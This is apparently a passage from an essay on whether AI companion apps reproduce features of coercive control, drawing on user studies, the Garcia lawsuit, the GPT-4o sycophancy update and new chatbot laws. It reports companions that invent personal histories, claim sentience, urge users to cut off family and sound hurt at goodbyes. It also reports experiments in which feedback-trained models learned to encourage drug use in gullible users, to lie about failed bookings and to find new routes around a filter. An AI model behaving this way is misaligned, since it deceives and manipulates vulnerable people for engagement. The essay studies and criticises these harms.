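### Comfort and support

Many users say their companions help them, and some of this help is visible in the conversations. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her companion that it had helped to keep her alive. It had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Lexa's user said talking to it had brought her relief. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which companions made people less lonely, largely because people felt heard. The wider evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which users credited a companion with easing suicidal thoughts, and another that linked regular use for companionship with lower well-being.

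A user's report that she felt better that evening is more trustworthy than Clare's approval of the life Mark had made for her, because the user is only describing a feeling she has just had.

A companion can comfort and deceive someone in the same message. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, felt his family didn't understand him. His companion told him it was autistic too and that its own family had seemed to hate it for that. He said being able to relate to it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Another participant, who was travelling alone, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant, which she found, and later told her it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had invented the trip, and said she no longer felt lonely.

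The woman recognised the story as fiction and enjoyed it, so she was not deceived. It is harder to say whether other users are deceived. One companion told its user that it truly existed and that this was "simply the truth". Another told a woman that it would find her at once if it ever came into the real world, and she concluded that it probably did love her.

### Teenagers and the *Garcia* case

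The interviews and the donated chats came from adults. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied younger users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers, and took 17,053 quotations from them. The posters said companions gave them comfort, a way to explore who they were, and a place to practise difficult conversations. They also described becoming too attached, neglecting school and friends, and companions drifting into romantic or sexual roles they did not want. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

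The study can't show how common these experiences are, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and instructed the software that picked out quotations to favour passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who got bored with a companion after a week would hardly appear. The researchers used a language model to estimate users' ages from clues such as mentions of exams and parents, without verifying them. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model missed about a quarter of those it should have selected. The quotations are mostly users' descriptions of their companions, which are weaker evidence of what the companions wrote than chat logs would be.

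Namvarpour and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots continued sexualised conversations after users said they were minors. Gradual build-up and the young person's apparent willingness do not excuse such a conversation, just as they do not excuse an adult who grooms a child.

The best-known lawsuit over a minor is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. Her complaint, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the company's characters, withdrew from offline activities and came to experience the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide.

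In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and no jury has ruled on whether the chatbot's messages contributed to Sewell's death.

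## Which condemned features an AI companion can reproduce

Suppose Clare had downloaded a companion app in her first lonely month in the city instead of going to Mark's discussion group. Two years later she talks to it for hours every evening, rarely sees her sister, and says it understands her better than people do. Perhaps nobody at the company or anywhere else planned this. To decide whether anyone has wronged her, we need to know which features of Mark's conduct an app can reproduce and which require a person.

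In the table, "observed" means researchers have found the feature in real conversations or users' accounts. "Plausible" means there is a known way for it to arise but little evidence that it has.

| Feature | Does it need a human mind? | How a companion could have it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise escalation | No | Each reply builds on what the user has already accepted | Observed, but not as a planned series |
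| Concealed destination | Yes, unless the model itself can plan | A company or other operator has an aim and hides it | Produced in experiments; in products, it depends on what the company knows |
| Isolation | No | Conversations take up the user's time, or the companion disparages other people | Observed in some cases |
| Dependency | No | The companion is always available, agreeable and familiar | Observed in a small share of users |
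| Later approval shaped by the process | No | Constant agreement changes the standards by which the user judges it | Observed in single cases, plausible more widely |
| Exploitative purpose | Yes | A company knowingly profits from use that harms people | Absent from the model, as far as anyone knows; alleged against companies |

The four features that need no mind can all arise from the way developers train these systems.

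### Training on approval and engagement

A language model first learns to imitate text. Developers then train it further with a reward signal, which is a score for each reply, and adjust the model so that it produces more replies like the high-scoring ones. If the score depends on how much users approve or how long they stay, training will strengthen any habit that raises it, whether the habit helps people or makes them feel guilty about leaving. A companion could learn to sound hurt at a goodbye as follows:

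1. The model answers goodbyes in many different ways, and by chance a few of the answers sound hurt.
2. People who receive those answers stay slightly longer on average.
3. Training makes such answers more common.
4. The new model produces more of them, some more hurt than before, and the company measures again.

This can happen without anyone thinking of guilt as a technique. A company could get the same result without retraining anything, by testing two versions of an app and keeping the one people use more. Unlike the groomer Elliott describes, who adjusts to one child, this loop fits an AI model to the average reaction of thousands of people.

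*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Outsiders seldom know what other companies optimise their chatbots for.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small, already safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up if the model encouraged them to give in. The model began doing so within a few rounds of retraining. In another, users wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

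Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. So Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would, and gave those users profiles that suggested they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage those users to take drugs and to behave properly with everyone else. It still did so when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

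A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 20% approve of flattery. Among the 2% who are vulnerable, 30% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of flattery.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 21.4% |
| Flatters only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

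Flattering everyone would be a disaster, but flattering only the vulnerable users gets the highest score. The improvement over honesty is

gain = share of vulnerable users × (their approval of flattery − their approval of honesty) = 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2 percentage points

The gain shrinks as the share of vulnerable users falls, but it never becomes negative, provided the model can identify them. A manager would probably be pleased to see approval rise from 79.0% to 80.2%.

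Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

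These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided which replies those users would like. The training conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became too unstable to increase the harm much. So the experiments showed that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people, but not that it can learn to gradually influence one person over two years. Training a model only on the next rating doesn't reward it for giving up a thumbs-up today to make Clare more dependent next month, but training it on whether she is still a customer next year might.

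### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

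Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and called its account an early assessment. Still, nobody there seems to have wanted a model that encouraged rash decisions, and the company got one partly by rewarding what users approved of. The episode also shows that people can break the feedback loop once they notice its effects.

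More recent research suggests that rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations might favour romantic messages and false claims of sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. People who are falling in love would talk for longer anyway, so the romantic messages may not have caused the difference. But a company that rewarded length without checking the content would risk training its model to send more romantic messages.

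### Escalation and isolation

An AI companion can escalate without a list of steps, because each reply continues the conversation so far. If Clare answers a flirtatious remark warmly, a slightly warmer remark is a natural continuation. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, found a less obvious route in the chats they studied. People usually grow close when one of them confides something risky and the other accepts it. Chatbots often treated an ordinary remark as a brave confession, then assured the user that it was safe to confide. This implied that the user had already taken a step towards intimacy. If people want to be consistent with what they have done, this might make the user more likely to take the next step.

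Nobody has shown, though, that a companion app holds back a larger request until the user is ready for it, as a groomer does.

A companion can also isolate a user without planning to. Hiniker and colleagues describe a chatbot that encouraged someone to cut off contact with another person, said ghosting was sometimes a "necessary boundary", and offered wording for the message. That might have been good advice if the other person was dangerous. It is harder to defend one companion's offer to help get the user's parents out of town, or another's proposal to run away from them. But one of the studies behind the paper used only a researcher's own test conversations on Character.AI, so some of the examples may never have reached an ordinary user.

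A companion can also isolate someone without criticizing her friends, simply by taking up her time. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a teenager who used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Lost time alone doesn't show that someone has been wronged, since writing a novel can also take up all of a person's evenings. If a companion only takes up Clare's time, she doesn't hear from her sister, as in an epistemic bubble. A companion that also keeps suggesting that her sister doesn't understand her is building an echo chamber, because it gives Clare a reason to distrust what her sister says.

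### Dependency without a landlord

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of users in a given week, or about 150,000 people for every 100 million users. Attachment is not always harmful, and it may be a result of distress as well as a cause. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Some of the adolescents may have been using AI to cope.

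Even harmless dependence gives a company power over its users. A teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user who said that after an upgrade it no longer felt like the same relationship at all. The companies may not have meant any harm. But if Clare relies on a companion for most of her affection, the company can alter or remove it at any time, and nothing forces it to consider her interests. On Pettit's view that is domination, though narrower than Mark's, because the company doesn't control her home or wages.

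Leaving an AI companion is hard mostly for emotional reasons. Knox and colleagues point out that relationships with companions have no natural end, whereas friends move away and courses of therapy finish. They quote a Replika user who couldn't work out how to make sure the companion would be all right without them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a design that uses people's attachment to press them to keep their accounts.

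A company could make leaving easier instead. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could have a happy ending, as some Tamagotchis did. Children were upset when one of these electronic pets, popular in the 1990s, died of neglect, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a mate and left. Knox and colleagues present this, like most of their proposals, as an idea to test.

### When the user comes to approve

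One woman in Hiniker and colleagues' research told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. It replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself. The companion persuaded her and changed one of her values, and she was glad of the change. She now regards backing down as "a really smart thing to do".

She may have been too hard on herself before, so the change could be an improvement. But companions often praise whatever users tell them about themselves. If hers would have praised persistence just as warmly, its praise was no evidence that giving up is wise, and her own approval of the result isn't much better evidence.

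This limits one proposed remedy. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change should help when people regret a flattering answer by the next morning, but much less with Clare, who after two years would give her companion the top rating by standards it had helped to form.

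Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a service next month. If Clare says at the start that she wants twenty minutes a day, the app has not yet had a chance to shape her answer. She may sensibly change her mind later, but a rise to four hours would at least be a reason to ask her again. Carroll and colleagues note that a company may not want to do what some of its users ask.

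### A destination that only the company has

A retention target might be that 40% of new users should still be using the app after a year. In a sense this is a destination, because the company wants Clare to still be using it next year. But she knows that every business, such as a gym, wants its customers to come back, so this aim isn't hidden from her. The company could also meet its target whatever she did with most of her life. Mark wanted her sister out of her life, but the company could do equally well if Clare saw her sister every Sunday and chatted to the app afterwards.

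The company has more to disclose once it knows how it is reaching the target. Suppose its tests show that people stay longer when their companion sounds hurt, and staff keep the behaviour for that reason. When the app tells Clare that it will be lonely without her, she takes this as part of its character. She might well react differently if she knew why the company had kept such messages. By the standard we applied to Mark, the company is hiding something it has reason to think would change her answer, even though the model has no destination.

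If the company released whichever version kept people longest, and nobody read the goodbyes, it would resemble the Mark who wanted only the next concession. It would begin to conceal something once it learned from complaints or its own data that users were losing sleep and friends.

The maker of a companion app may still be to blame if it avoids looking at the app's effects. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes attachment as a predictable result of systems optimised for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. It proposes asking whether companies recognise such tendencies as foreseeable and reduce them, instead of whether they intended them. Enough research has now been published that a maker could hardly claim it didn't foresee them.

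An operator could also give a chatbot a much more specific goal, such as persuading people to buy a product. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a goal hidden from her. It cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs, at least briefly, in everyday conversations about advice. The experiments show that a chatbot can pursue a hidden goal with some success, but they don't show that any companion app has one.

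### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Carroll and colleagues ask separately whether an AI system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require the system to be conscious.

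One possible test for planning is to block a behaviour and see whether the system finds another way to the same result. If engineers stopped a companion from sounding hurt and it immediately began hinting at secrets to keep the same person talking, that would suggest planning. The model in the booking experiment also found a new method when the filter stopped its lies, but only over further rounds of training. Training produced the new method, so the model need not have had a plan in any single conversation.

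Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, much as Nora might have defended what she did to Sam. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these justifications suggest intent but don't prove it.

Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in a definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent yet, but without it a system could count as manipulative because of one accidental reply. They are more confident that manipulation must be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Like other accounts that require hidden influence, this one doesn't count guilt trips as manipulation, such as a companion begging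 Clare not to log off.

The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes done openly and that its essential feature is carelessness. He later changed the word because it made people think of someone lazy, while many manipulators scheme with great care. In his view, manipulators choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it shows the other person good reasons.

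The hurt goodbye fits this description well. Training kept it because people stayed, and would have kept it whether or not Clare had any reason to stay. We can apply the idea of indifference to the company, since it seems odd to apply it to software that may be incapable of caring about anything. A company that rewards longer conversations without checking what makes them longer is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if nobody there wants to manipulate anyone.

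Klenk's account may cover too much. A café owner who plays cheerful music because customers then buy more cake isn't showing them reasons to buy it, yet few people would say that he wrongs them. The account is therefore more useful for identifying unintended manipulation than for judging how serious it is. To judge that, we also need to know what the person loses because of the influence and how easily she could escape it.

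An exploitative purpose is different, because somebody has to have one. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how each pattern they describe could make money. A needy companion, for example, could encourage people to buy it virtual gifts. But a behaviour can be profitable without anyone having chosen it, and the researchers accept that such patterns may be unintended by-products of training. Clare's complaint would then be more like one about a car with faulty brakes. The manufacturer didn't want her to crash, but it should have tested the brakes, and it wrongs its customers if it discovers the fault and keeps selling the car.

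### What a companion lacks and what Mark lacked

A companion can't hit Clare, lock the door or stand outside her office. It doesn't own her flat, and it can't control her wages unless she gives it access to her bank account. It usually has no group around it, so she won't meet friendly people every week who all believe that talking to an app for four hours is the right way to live. Leaving is also easier for her than for most women leaving a man like Mark, because she can delete the app in a minute with her sister beside her and sleep in her own bed that night.

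Mark had limits that a companion doesn't have. He slept, went to work and sometimes lost patience, and on evenings when he was out, Clare could have called a friend. The app answers even at three in the morning and can keep a record of every fear she has mentioned. People may also find it easier to confide in something that can't gossip. The app may adapt its tone to her personality too, while Mark's ability to do that depended on how well he understood her.

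Scale may be the largest difference. Mark spent two years on one woman, so his methods could never have reached many people. An app can hold millions of conversations at very little cost, and it can be profitable even if only a few users become dependent. A mistake in a single model also reaches all its users at once, as happened with GPT-4o. But a company can also correct a model for everyone at once, which is impossible with controlling boyfriends. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day.

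### What the new laws cover

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states this year, of which 16 have become law. New York passed the first such law in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. The table compares these and some other measures with the condemned features.

| Measure | Must users learn it is a machine? | Escalation | Isolation or dependency | Breaks or leaving |
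|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Yes, repeatedly | No | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | Yes, if they could be misled, and always for known minors | Only sexual content involving minors | No | Break reminders for minors every three hours |
| Typical state proposals in 2026 | Yes, at intervals | For minors, limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards | Not directly | Only where such limits cover it |
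| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | Only through its ban on harmful manipulation | Same | Same |
| Virginia's SB 796, not passed | Yes, every 30 minutes | No | Operators must look for emotional dependence and reduce its risks | No |
| Federal KIDS Act, passed by the House | Yes | No | No | Break reminders for minors after three hours |

New York and California also require companies to have a way of responding when users express suicidal thoughts. That may save lives, but many dependent users never reach such a crisis.

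Almost every measure requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. This would protect someone who believed she had met a man online. But most of the adults in the interviews and experiments knew what they were talking to, and some stayed, felt guilty or became frightened anyway. Unlike David Molko, who needed to be told who his new friends were, Clare already knows that her companion is an app. It would be more useful to tell her why it keeps asking her to stay. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that comes closer to this by pointing out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

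The break reminders are also weak. Someone who chats with a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening, or nearly twenty hours a week, might never see a reminder that appears after three hours. In California, an adult like Clare wouldn't be entitled to one. Some proposals are far stricter with children. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate, would ban minors from using AI companions.

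Virginia's SB 796 is the only measure in the table that deals with dependence directly, but it would be hard to comply with. Software that looks for rare signs of overreliance is likely to give many false warnings, and a company would have to read private conversations closely to reduce them. JCOTS also doubts whether a law should single out products sold as companions. It cites a British survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a companion product. Most of the rest had used general assistants like ChatGPT.

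The EU's ban is the broadest rule. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. In principle, the ban could cover a companion that turns people of any age against their families or frightens them out of leaving.

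Whether the EU AI Act applies depends largely on the word "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, proposed a definition of intent that did not require human-like reasoning, to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. The final text covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, which should make it harder for a company to plead good intentions. A company could still argue that a technique which emerged from training was not purposefully manipulative, but that argument would be weak if its staff had measured the effect and kept it. Clare would also have to show significant harm, and a court might not think that two years of evenings qualify.

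A separate provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, though it is probably what would make Clare easiest to keep as a user.

Hiniker and colleagues propose that companies should never optimise these systems for engagement or attachment. This rule would protect adults as well as children, and would remove one source of escalation, isolation and difficulty in leaving without requiring anyone to read Clare's conversations. To enforce the rule, regulators would need to see how companies train and choose their models. Even then, a company that tracked only its revenue could end up selecting much the same behaviour.
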